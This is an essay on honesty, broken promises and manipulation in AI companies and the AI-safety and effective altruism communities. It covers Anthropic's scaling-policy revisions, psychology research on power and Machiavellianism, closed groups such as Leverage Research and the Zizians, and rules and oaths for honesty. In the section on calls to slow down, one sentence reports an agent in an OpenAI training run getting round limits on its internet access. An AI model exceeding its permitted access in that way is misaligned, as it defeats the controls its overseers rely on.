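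TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had told investors that it intended to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This was consistent with *Core Views*, which said that safety research required frontier models. But anyone who had read only *Core Views* would have been surprised by how hard Anthropic planned to compete.

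In September 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, in which it pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A pledge like this addresses the main weakness in the argument for racing, because a careful company states in advance when it will stop. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, saying that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate ones. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it reduced the range of insiders that its security had to stop from stealing a model.

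In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general pledge to pause. It would now delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a set of safety goals. It said that the thresholds had proved hard to measure, that governments had not followed with regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody.

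Critics answered that the pledge had mattered precisely because competitors might carry on, since a company doesn't need to promise to stop if stopping wouldn't put it at a disadvantage. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. But he told Time he worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

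Kaplan's reasoning is plausible, since a pause might achieve little if less careful rivals would take Anthropic's place. But Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, so it misjudged either what a pause would achieve or what it would be willing to give up.

### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This supports the claim that people listen to the leader of a company at the frontier. It also suggests that the race is less inevitable than its participants used to say, since four of the people running it said they would prefer a slower one.

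Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that it is illegal for rivals to agree to restrain their own progress. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They cite a statement from July in which senior staff at several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the American government to mediate between the companies, or at least permit them to cooperate.

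The companies' actions since then have been mixed. Reuters reported that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. Later in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause was a response to a failure, not part of an agreement, but it shows that a leading company can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals. Both companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. A few weeks is too short to tell whether the September statements will change the pace of the race.

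### Telling deception from a change of mind

When a company breaks a promise, its leaders may have been lying from the start, may have fooled themselves, or may have learned something that changed their minds. Outsiders can't directly observe what the leaders were thinking, but each explanation predicts somewhat different evidence.

| Evidence | Deception | Self-deception | Honest change of mind |
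| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private records from the time | Contradict the public statement | Match it, but skip the awkward question | Show doubts growing as evidence arrives |
| Conditions set in advance | The people who set them never meant to keep them | They meant them, then reinterpret them when they become costly | They keep them, or change them before they become costly |
| Direction of revisions | Towards the company's interest, often announced late | Towards its interest, each time with a sincere reason | Sometimes against its interest |

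The direction of revisions is the easiest of these to check. People who weigh evidence fairly should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they could, they should change them now. If each revision were equally likely to make a policy stricter or looser, four loosenings in a row would happen one time in 16. That calculation assumes that the revisions are independent, but a single cause, such as growing competition, could explain all of them. It is also easy to cheat by counting only the revisions that fit.

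Brockman kept work journals at OpenAI, which Musk's lawyers used as evidence. In late 2017 he wrote that he did not want to say the founders were committed to the non-profit, because that would have been a lie if they became a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI answered that Musk had taken the journals out of context and had himself wanted a for-profit company. Brockman may have been planning to deceive Musk or trying to avoid deceiving him. Either way, the entry shows he recognised that claiming to be committed could be dishonest, which makes self-deception a less likely explanation in his case.

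Sutskever's email and Brockman's draft for Wired agree about what OpenAI might do, so outright deception about openness is unlikely. The changes in corporate structure all gave investors more. OpenAI's stated reason for them, that computing power had become extremely expensive, was true and appears in emails from 2017, long before the public heard about it. The limit that survived was the non-profit's control, in good part because of the attorney general. These tests can't settle much about the board's accusation against Altman without the full WilmerHale report.

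Anthropic did well to set conditions in advance, because outsiders could then hold the company to them. It also announced that it was dropping the pledge, whereas someone trying to deceive would probably have kept the wording and quietly ignored it. But most of the important changes to the policy from 2023 to 2026 gave the company more freedom. In May 2025, however, it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure that the model required them, and those safeguards cost money and annoyed some users. Amodei's call for a slower race also goes against the company's commercial interest unless its rivals slow down too.

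Anthropic's leaders probably meant the pledge and overestimated how willing they would be to keep it. That is close to self-deception, though an honest misjudgement of the political future would look much the same. Private forecasts from 2023 could help show whether the leaders mistakenly thought that regulation would probably arrive in time, or avoided asking themselves what they would do without it, a question on which the pledge depended.

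### Does power make people dishonest?

The argument for racing assumes that careful people will stay careful after they win. Yudkowsky's rule against cheating for power, discussed earlier, is based on the opposite assumption, which psychologists have tried to test.

In a 2010 experiment, Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky asked some participants to recall a time when they had power and others a time when they lacked it. Half of each group then rolled dice in private and reported the result, with higher rolls earning more lottery tickets. Those who had recalled having power reported higher numbers on average, which suggests that more of them lied. The other half judged how acceptable it is to exaggerate travel expenses, and those who had recalled having power judged it less acceptable. The sample was small, and Stapel later admitted to inventing data in many other studies, though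 investigators did not find that he had done so in this one. Recalling a powerful moment is also very different from running a company, and participants may have guessed how the experimenter expected a powerful person to behave.

Research on "power posing" shows how fragile such findings can be. Dana Carney and colleagues reported in 2010 that standing in an expansive posture changed people's hormone levels and made them take more risks, and researchers later claimed that it also made people more likely to cheat. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the 2010 experiment with a much larger sample, people said they felt more powerful, but their hormone levels and risk-taking did not change. Carney has since said she does not believe the effects are real.

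In experiments published in 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had leaders divide real money between themselves and a group of followers. Leaders could take more for themselves at the group's expense, and they did so more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In a second experiment, people who had scored higher on a measure of honesty behaved better at first, but power made them more selfish over time too. The experiments measured selfishness, not lying, and the stakes were small. But they are better evidence than the studies of memory and posture, because participants had real control over other people's money.

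The evidence that power corrupts honest people is therefore suggestive but not strong, and none of it comes from people who believe they are saving the world. A founder who expects to stay careful after winning the race has even less evidence for that expectation, and has to rely mostly on their opinion of themselves.

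## Manipulative individuals and closed groups

Some people may have been manipulative before they joined, whereas most of the explanations so far describe decent people led astray by money, praise or power. A movement that hands out grants, trusts newcomers who share its worries and offers them a part in saving the world will attract people who are good at faking those worries. They may also rise faster than their colleagues by flattering the people in charge, taking credit for other people's work and quietly undermining competitors.

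Even a modest advantage in promotion adds up over several rounds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2 per cent of a movement's members are highly manipulative, and that each of them is twice as likely to be promoted in each round as any other member. After three rounds, about 14 per cent of the people at that level would be highly manipulative, even though power had not corrupted any of them. Teaching members to reason more carefully would do little to fix this problem.

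### Measuring Machiavellianism

The psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis published the first widely used questionnaire on Machiavellianism in their 1970 book *Studies in Machiavellianism*. Christie had begun by collecting statements from Machiavelli's writings and asking people how much they agreed. The best-known version, Mach IV, has 20 statements. People score higher if they agree with statements in favour of flattery or deceit, and lower if they agree with statements about trusting people.

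Christie and Geis also tested whether high scorers behave differently. In one experiment, three people sat around a table with ten dollars on it. Any two of them could keep the money if they agreed how to split it, leaving the third with nothing. High scorers took more than half the money on average. In general, they did best when they met the others face to face and could improvise, as people often can in fundraising and office politics.

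In 2002 Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped Machiavellianism with narcissism and psychopathy as the "dark triad", and researchers later added sadism. People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, so some psychologists measure a single "dark factor", or D. It is a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly while holding beliefs that justify it.

Machiavellianism scores predict some bad behaviour. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann cite a 2016 study that linked Machiavellianism and psychopathy to a greater readiness to lie, including when the stakes are high. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found in a 2012 meta-analysis that employees with higher Machiavellianism did slightly worse at their jobs and behaved badly at work more often. These are modest average tendencies, so a high score is weak evidence that a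 particular person has lied.

The questionnaires may also miss the people who matter most, such as someone who spends five years earning a charity's trust before abusing it. In theory, Machiavellians plan patiently, unlike reckless psychopaths. But when Joshua Miller and colleagues compared questionnaires for the two traits in 2017, they found that both described much the same impulsive, disagreeable person.

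### How common such people are

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann worry about malevolent people gaining control of governments, companies or advanced AI. They argue that such people tend to want power more than others do, that some of their traits help them get it, and that once in power they take bigger risks and make threats more readily. The most dangerous are callous but self-controlled. Psychiatrists and courts mostly see the impulsive ones, because the self-controlled ones seldom commit obvious crimes or seek treatment. Many dictators have passed themselves off as selfless visionaries.

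Althaus and Baumann's main historical evidence is Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They acknowledge that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extreme ideology might explain the harm better than malevolence does. They are only "somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders cause wider dangers such as wars and arms races. Dictators are also a poor guide to how charity directors behave, because directors can't imprison their critics.

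A later essay, *What is malevolence?*, collects estimates of how common these traits are. A meta-analysis of 16 samples, covering 11,497 adults, put the rate of psychopathy at 4.5 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 7.9. The figure was 1.2 per cent with the standard clinical checklist, which gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. A survey of 43,093 Americans put the rate of narcissistic personality disorder at 6.2 per cent when a diagnosis required at least one symptom to cause trouble in the person's social life or work. Other researchers got 1 per cent from the same survey by requiring every symptom to cause distress or impairment. These traits vary by degree, so the estimates depend heavily on where researchers draw the line.

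Answers to single questions can look worse. In a dataset of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, 14.5 per cent strongly agreed that it is wise to keep information to use against people later, though some of them may only have been thinking of protecting themselves from someone dishonest, such as a bad landlord. On a website that offers the D questionnaire to anyone, about 3 per cent of people scored at least as high as someone who agreed with every dark statement and disagreed with every kind one, but these people chose to take the test and are not a random sample.

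Scores seem to be higher among people with some power. The rate of psychopathy was 12.9 per cent in samples from certain professions, including managers and executives. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on D than students, on a scale from 1 to 5. This may be because manipulative people seek power, or because competing for power makes people more ruthless. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure the same people before and after they gain power.

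Nobody has measured these traits in a representative sample of the AI safety community or of effective altruists. *What is malevolence?* suggests that effective altruism may appeal to "communal narcissists", who want admiration for being exceptionally caring, but expects most of its members to have fewer dark traits than the average person. Some of its authors became interested in the subject after personal experience with highly narcissistic and Machiavellian members. The essay adds that dark traits can coexist with sincere moral beliefs. Stalin, who probably had such traits, repeatedly risked prison and his life for communism before he took power. A manipulative person in a movement to prevent extinction may therefore sincerely want to prevent it.

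### Why screening mostly flags the wrong people

Suppose an organisation tests 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 are highly manipulative. The test identifies 70 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 112 people, 14 of them highly manipulative and 98 not. Only one in eight of those flagged is highly manipulative, and the test misses six applicants who are.

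More generally, the proportion of flags that are correct is *rt*/(*rt* + *f*(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the share of applicants who are manipulative, *t* is the share of manipulative applicants the test flags, and *f* is the share of other applicants it flags. With the same test but 100 manipulative applicants instead of 20, 70 of 160 flags would be correct, or about 44 per cent. Flags are therefore more reliable in groups that attract more manipulators, but an organisation seldom knows how many it attracts.

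The calculation also assumes that people answer truthfully. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones found that people told to make a good impression could improve their scores on personality tests by roughly half a standard deviation or more. Applicants can easily guess which answer an employer wants to a question about deceiving people. If half of the 14 manipulative people the test would have caught fake their answers well enough to pass, only 7 of the 105 people it flags are manipulative. A person who passes then has about a 1.5 per cent chance of being manipulative, compared with 2 per cent for an applicant who never took the test. An honest applicant who admits to occasional spite may also lose the job.

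*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* proposes research into tests for malevolence that people can't manipulate. Former colleagues could be interviewed, although a charming person may have fooled them too. Brain scans might be harder to cheat, but no existing scan can detect malevolence. Governments could also misuse such tests to brand their opponents psychopaths.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If former colleagues' reports were as accurate as the questionnaire and independent of it, about 20 of the 112 flagged applicants would fail both, and half of those would be manipulative. But anyone rejecting only those 20 would let in half of the manipulators who applied. Using both checks may be worthwhile for choosing a chief executive, since an organisation can spend weeks checking a few candidates, but it is a bad way to decide who may attend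 a conference.

### How groups become closed

A manipulative person can do far more harm in a group whose members have no one else to turn to. Groups often become closed through a series of steps, each taken for a practical reason. If a discovery might help someone build dangerous AI, members stop telling their friends what they are working on. Rents are high and the hours are long, so colleagues share a house. Before long, one leader may control a member's salary, home and reputation in the only field they care about, and leaving would mean losing all three.

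A group that thinks the world depends on its members' abilities also has a reason to work on their minds. Members may spend hours describing their fears and shameful memories to a colleague or manager who is supposed to help them think more clearly. This can help, but it gives the listener a lot of power. If someone objects to a plan, the leader can treat the objection as a psychological problem instead of answering it. People who have learned to distrust their own judgement may accept this. Friends and relatives who raise concerns sound as if they don't understand the work, and members tell them less as their criticism of the group increases.

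Urgency makes all of this easier, because people in a hurry overlook things they would normally notice. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson published an experiment in which theology students walked to another building to give a short talk. On the way they passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who had just been told they were late. Students who were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan were not clearly more likely to help. The experiment had only 40 participants, and they were hurried for only a few minutes. But someone who believes that humanity has five years left may feel hurried all the time, and may keep putting off helping a colleague in distress.

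### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders, who had trained as a philosopher, founded Leverage Research in 2011. Its members wanted to understand the human mind well enough to become far more capable, and then to use their new abilities to improve the world. AI was one concern among several. Leverage organised some of effective altruism's early conferences. The group broke up in 2019, and a much smaller organisation that studies the history of science kept the name.

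In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, published a long account of her time there. She wrote that saving the world was supposed to depend on young people transforming themselves into the equivalent of Elon Musk. Members had regular sessions in which someone examined their beliefs and emotions, and that person sometimes also had authority over them at work. Many of them lived together. She said that some members came to believe they could harm each other's minds, and even talked about demons. She also said she had symptoms of trauma for a long time after she left. An agreement about what members would disclose after the breakup added to her fear of speaking publicly.

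Anders replied that month in a public letter, expressing sympathy for people who had been hurt and promising more openness about the group's past. Leverage later published an inquiry into members' experiences, which reported that many had valued their time there, while a few had found it very bad. Leverage ran the inquiry itself, so it is not independent evidence, but at least one former member has publicly said something similar. Cathleen, who had worked there for years, defended attempting something so ambitious and objected to how outsiders had treated the group.

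These accounts can all be accurate, because members belonged to different teams and had different supervisors. Curzi's account describes nearly every step by which groups become closed, but it doesn't show that Anders or anyone else set out to exploit people. A leader who sincerely believed in his psychological theory could have set up the same sessions and shared houses, with little reason to suspect that they were harmful.

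### The Zizians

Outsiders call the people around Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who writes as Ziz, "Zizians". LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s because she was worried about AI, and attended events run by CFAR, the workshop organisation that Anna Salamon co-founded. She came to believe that CFAR and MIRI were corrupt. In November 2019, LaSota and three others put on robes and masks and blocked the way to a CFAR retreat, and police arrested all four.

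By then LaSota had her own following. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* describes a group of young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. LaSota taught on her blog that the two halves of a person's brain could have different identities and moral characters. Some members lived in converted trucks on land in Vallejo, California, owned by Curtis Lind, who tried to evict them for not paying rent.

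Six people have died in events that investigators link to the group. In November 2022, according to prosecutors, members attacked Lind, who shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian. The following month, the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind, who was due to testify about the attack on him, was killed in January 2025. Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland and a member of the group, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout beside a Vermont highway.

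LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that the group is a cult, according to HeadTopics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*. In February 2026, The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven members were in jail and none of their cases had gone to trial. The cases have progressed slowly since then.

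In Vermont, federal prosecutors want the death penalty for Teresa Youngblut, who was driving the car that Maland stopped. They say she opened fire on the agents without warning, and she has pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers dispute the official account of the stop, claiming that the agents already knew Bauckholt's visa was valid and decided to remove the pair from the car by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling" (NEPM, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026). At the end of September the judge held the first hearing in more than a year and complained that the government was sharing its evidence too slowly (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026). She set another hearing for 23 November.

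Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026 with killing her parents, as Ramer reported in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*. She denies it. In California, Maximilian Snyder has pleaded not guilty to murdering Lind. Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham have pleaded not guilty to attempting to murder Lind during a fight in 2022, and they also face murder charges over Borhanian's death in that fight.

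LaSota faces no charge over any of the deaths. Moise (2026) says in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* that she could receive up to 15 years in prison if a federal court in Maryland convicts her of illegally possessing guns and ammunition. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she has pleaded not guilty and will represent herself. On 24 November the judge refused to release her before trial, calling her a flight risk and a danger. Ngo reports the ruling in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*, an openly hostile article that quotes the order. In an earlier article, *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, Ngo says that the state of Maryland suspended its own case against her in August. Ngo adds that the state also suspended its case against Daniel Blank, whom police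 had arrested with LaSota and Zajko, and that he is now free of court restrictions.

Nobody can reliably say before the trials how much LaSota controlled the people around her. That newspapers call her a cult leader does not show that she planned the killings. It would be a mistake to blame the killings mainly on fear of AI, because the known disputes were about rent, a witness and a police stop, and thousands of people who share that fear have hurt no one.

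### Which groups stayed healthy

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, compared several such groups in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), drawing partly on interviews with insiders. Brennan traced some of their appeal to Yudkowsky's early writing, which suggested that people who learned to think better could do extraordinary things. Many readers moved to the Bay Area hoping for this and found themselves much the same as before. A leader who claimed to have the missing technique could then seem very convincing.

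Brennan found that the unhealthy groups cut members off from other people and spent enormous amounts of time discussing each other's minds. Groups did better when they had practical work to do and members kept friends outside the group. Practical work produces results that a leader can't easily explain away. Everyone can see when a team's software doesn't run, but nobody can easily disprove a leader's claim that a colleague secretly wants to sabotage the group.

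The comparison covers few groups, and people hear much more often about the ones that went wrong. Some of the difference might also arise because people with steadier lives prefer practical work. Even so, Brennan's account fits Leverage better than a story about one bad person, because it can explain why members of the same organisation had such different experiences.

### Weighing selection against situation

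If a few manipulative people cause most of the trouble, the same people should draw complaints at one organisation after another, while colleagues working under the same conditions should mostly behave well. Bankman-Fried fits this pattern, since former staff called him dishonest years before FTX collapsed. This explanation also accounts for why most people who worry about extinction never deceive or exploit anyone, even when they work long hours for a leader they admire.

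Selection is much worse at explaining the followers. A closed group needs many people who go along with the leader, pass on the rules and put pressure on doubters, and it is unlikely that all of them were manipulative when they arrived. Their circumstances explain their behaviour better. If someone helped to isolate a housemate when they were 24 and has lived an ordinary, considerate life since leaving, the group probably influenced what they did more than their character did.

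The two explanations also work together. A manipulative person has a reason to look for a group where nobody checks the leader's claims and, once in charge, a reason to close it further. An organisation that removes this person but leaves one person or group in control of everyone's job, home and therapy remains vulnerable to the next manipulator. Changing those conditions also protects members from a well-meaning leader who is wrong, which no personality test can do. The evidence for this is mostly case studies, but the weakness of screening follows from simple arithmetic and is a good reason to rely more on changing conditions than on judging character, except when choosing people for the most powerful posts.

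Belief in imminent catastrophe makes manipulation in closed groups easier. Leaders can plausibly cite it to justify secrecy and overwork, and a complaint about a housemate or a manager can seem petty beside the end of the world. Members who think of leaving may also feel that they would be abandoning everyone they might have saved. But if the belief raised the share of people who join a harmful closed group tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, 99 per cent of believers would still not join one.

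Groups can also become closed without believing that the world is about to end. Synanon began in California in 1958 as a community with the practical and humane purpose of helping people recover from drug addiction. Its members lived and worked together under its founder, Charles Dederich, and held long sessions in which they attacked each other's faults. Over time the group became violent towards people who left or criticised it, and in 1978 two members put a rattlesnake in the letterbox of a lawyer who had sued it.

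## Rules and habits that keep a group honest

People who work on extinction risk may give an official a slightly misleading answer, or stop checking a belief that their job depends on. Both are more likely than living in a closed group or working under a skilled manipulator, which most of them will never do. Rules about honesty are meant to prevent misleading answers, while habits such as recording forecasts are meant to keep people checking their beliefs.

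### Three rules about lying

The simplest rule forbids lying altogether. Immanuel Kant defended it even for the case of a murderer who comes to the door looking for someone hiding in the house. Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally* (2017), finds this easier to defend than most people do. He writes that an honest person could shut the door, shout or fight, and that training good habits is more efficient than working out the best thing to say each time. People get better at what they usually try to do, whether that is informing others or manipulating them. He thinks the argument is much weaker for a family hiding Jews from the Nazis, because people living under such a government have reason to stop cooperating with it in many ways.

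A ban on lying protects against the kind of naive consequentialism illustrated by the FTX case, because people can obey the ban without estimating what a lie would achieve. Yudkowsky's 2008 rule against cheating to gain power is based on a similar distrust of such estimates.

People who adopt a ban on lying often mean only that they won't say anything literally false. For years Yudkowsky followed a rule of this kind, which he calls the wizard's code after a line in a novel by Ursula Le Guin. It forbids literal falsehoods but allows withholding the truth. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Yudkowsky writes that the code makes a speaker easier to believe, and that checking whether every sentence is true clears half-truths from one's own mind. But he never urged it on others, because it favours people who are quick with words. Someone who feels terrible and is asked "How are you?" has about a second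 to think of a true reply such as "Getting along".

The code also has large gaps. *On lies and liars* reports an argument that omissions can't be lies, because witnesses in court have to swear separately to tell "the whole truth". The person making this argument also planned to keep withholding their most relevant opinions from the public. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* adds that ordinary words are ambiguous, so speakers have some leeway even in what counts as "literally false".

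Strict honesty could encourage self-deception. Christiano (2016), in *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*, argues that many biases come from a strong desire to look good combined with a limited ability to lie. His example is someone who sets off ten minutes late and sincerely tells a friend to expect them sooner than is realistic. Hoffman replied that he had largely stopped doing this by picturing how the journey would actually go instead of willing himself to be on time, and that he now often arrives before his revised estimate. If he is right, a ban on lying works best for people who also practise making honest estimates.

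Christiano proposed a different rule in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He weighs the consequences of each option as usual, but pretends that choosing it causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is tempted to pass on a friend's secret, he counts what he would have lost if the friend had foreseen this and never confided in him. That loss is usually larger than anything he could gain by sharing the secret.

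Christiano also argues that a low chance of exposure is a weaker excuse than it looks. If Alice has a 5 per cent chance of noticing Bob's bad behaviour instead of a 50 per cent chance, he expects her to react about ten times as strongly when she does notice. She needs a harsher penalty to deter him, and because she has seen fewer cases, she learns more from each one. In the notation used earlier, *h* rises as *p* falls, and their product stays roughly the same.

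Hoffman objected that the rule gives way to group pressure. A person who lives among Nazis and imagines the neighbours knowing everything has a reason to go along with them. Christiano answered that the neighbours would learn only how that person would behave if they were a dissident. Hoffman thought that revealing even this would be dangerous, because conformist groups punish anyone who stops to think. A milder form of this problem could arise for a researcher who imagines all her colleagues knowing that she would criticise their main funder.

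*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* raises another doubt: people trust someone who abhors lying more than someone who avoids it to protect a reputation. Six years after writing the essay, Christiano still broadly endorsed it, but he had come to think that his attempts to justify ordinary morality purely by its consequences involved some motivated reasoning.

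Yudkowsky devised meta-honesty because he knew that he would sometimes break the wizard's code. He would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic, and if he had spent last night hiding a fugitive from an unjust drug law, he would lie to a friend who casually asked what he had done. Refusing to answer the friend would give him away unless he also refused after ordinary nights. Similarly, a navy's refusal to say which submarines carry nuclear weapons gives nothing away only because the navy always refuses.

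Meta-honesty requires a person to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and to tell the truth when asked in what circumstances they would lie. If a friend asks Yudkowsky whether he would lie to conceal a secret relationship, he can truthfully say that he would refuse to discuss it but wouldn't lie. People may not use such questions to extract particular facts, and a speaker who suspects someone of doing so can decline to answer. Before telling any lie, the speaker should ask whether they would publicly defend lying in that situation.

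Yudkowsky worried that people would take this as permission to lie as long as they admitted to being liars. He also suspected that people take a rule with open exceptions less seriously than one that claims to be absolute, even if everybody quietly makes exceptions to both.

### A question from a legislator

An adviser thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. A legislator who will soon vote on a modest safety bill asks her in private how likely extinction is. She expects that if she tells him her real estimate, she will sound like a crank and the bill will lose his vote.

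| What she could do | Never say anything false | Christiano's rule | Meta-honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say "about 1 per cent" | Rules it out | Rules it out, because legislators who knew she did this would ignore her figures | Rules it out, unless she would defend the lie publicly |
| Say only that experts disagree | Allows it | Rules it out if she means to mislead | Depends on what an unusually honest person would do |
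| Openly decline to give a figure | Allows it | Allows it if she would be happy for him to know why | Allows it |
| If he asks whether she would ever understate a risk | Lets her decline | Favours a straight answer | Requires a true answer or an open refusal |

All three rules rightly count against giving the low figure. *Let the lie come into the world* compares lying to friends with stealing their car keys, because false beliefs make people less able to get what they want. A legislator who hears "1 per cent" may vote against a stronger bill that he would have supported if he had heard "20 per cent".

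The rules differ most over evasive answers. The wizard's code permits her to say only that experts disagree, because that is true. Christiano's rule doesn't, because she would not want every legislator to know that she talks about disagreement when her own estimate would be unwelcome. He writes that an ally bound only by the literal content of their words is barely more useful than one with no scruples. She also can't assume that the legislator would mind an omission less than a lie. Yudkowsky cites a paper reporting seven experiments with 3,883 people, in which speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a well-meant lie, while the people they were speaking to often thought the reverse.

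Christiano's rule has an exception, but it doesn't help her. He says he would probably lie if refusing to answer would reveal something he wanted to hide. Her refusal would do that, because an adviser who thought the risk was tiny would say so. But she still has to imagine the legislator knowing her policy. If he knew that she says "1 per cent" whenever the truth is awkward, the figure would not reassure him, so the lie would gain her nothing.

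The exception makes more sense if the legislator instead asks whether a particular company has told her about a failed safety test, and she has promised the company not to say. If she refused to answer, he would probably infer that it has. The wizard's code would still require her to refuse or to avoid the question with a true statement. Christiano would probably lie, while meta-honesty would let her lie only if she were willing to defend that kind of lie in public. Many legislators would be angry to learn that she had lied about a failed test, so she should be slow to make promises that could put her in this position.

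People who advise governments are probably safest combining a ban on false statements with Christiano's question about omissions. Outsiders can check whether a statement was false, and imagining the listener's reaction catches much of the deception that the ban misses. Yudkowsky's contribution is most useful between colleagues, who may sincerely disagree about what honesty requires and may not discover this until one of them feels betrayed. But nobody has tested whether groups that adopt any of these rules deceive people less.

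### Promises to be honest

A simpler method that researchers have tested is to ask people to promise honesty just before they have a chance to cheat. In theory, the promise makes it harder for people to cheat and still think well of themselves.

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment. The researchers collected 98 suggestions for oaths from others in the field, chose 20 and added a plain one for comparison. They assigned each of 21,506 people in Britain and the United States one of the 21 oaths or none, and paid them for a sorting task. Participants reported their own earnings and paid a 35 per cent tax on the amount they reported, with no penalty for cheating.

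| Oath | People who under-reported | Tax lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| "I will provide honest information in this study" | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| The same promise, but about reporting income from the sorting task | 18.5% | 11.6% |
| Adds that the study forbids misreporting | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| Adds "I am an honest person" | 27.8% | 17.9% |
| Adds that the aim is to earn fellow citizens' trust | 28.8% | 21.2% |

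Ten of the 21 oaths clearly helped, raising the share of income people declared by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. On average, the 21 oaths had a very small effect of 0.09 standard deviations. The best oath's effect was 0.17 after correction for the optimiser's curse described earlier, which is above the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. Experts did not predict which oaths would work best, though they did better than laypeople. The peer-reviewed version, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*, reaches the same overall conclusion.

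The promises that worked best named the behaviour or left little room for excuses. Young (2025), in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, points out that promises about moral character or vague social responsibility generally failed. A charity that asks staff to "act with integrity" is therefore using the weaker kind of promise. It might do better to have each fundraiser promise, just before writing to a donor, to say how many former participants they contacted and who chose those participants.

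Other studies are less encouraging. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an average effect of 0.13 standard deviations across several studies, but in one of them the oath made people more dishonest. Zickfeld and colleagues note that field trials on tax, exams and insurance claims have had mixed results or found no effect.

*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports a small experiment in which some future managers could sign an honesty oath. Lies made up 41 per cent of this group's messages to another player, compared with 56 per cent in the group without an oath, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. The oath reduced selfish lies by more than half but had much less effect on lies that benefited both players. People who exaggerate a danger to prevent a catastrophe usually think their lie benefits everyone, so an oath may do little to stop them.

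### The study about signing first

A famous 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and four colleagues relied partly on fabricated data about the mileage that customers had reported to a car insurer. The paper reported that people were more truthful if they signed an honesty declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Some government agencies adopted the idea.

In 2020 the original team and other researchers published new experiments in which signing first made no difference. They also posted the old insurance data online. The following year three researchers who run the blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data could not be real. Customers' reported mileages, for instance, were spread evenly up to a fixed limit and then stopped, as if a random number generator had produced them. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021.

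Dan Ariely, the author who obtained the insurance data, denied falsifying it. In 2023 Data Colada accused another author, Francesca Gino, of tampering with a different experiment in the same paper. A Harvard investigation found that she had committed research misconduct, and Harvard later revoked her tenure. She denies falsifying data.

Ariely and Nina Mazar, another author of the retracted paper, were among the many researchers behind the large experiment on oaths, but Zickfeld ran it and analysed the data, and three other colleagues helped check the work. The experiment doesn't show that signing before reporting works better than signing afterwards, because everyone who took an oath did so before reporting their income. An oath immediately before the report worked slightly better than an earlier one.

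### Written beliefs and scored forecasts

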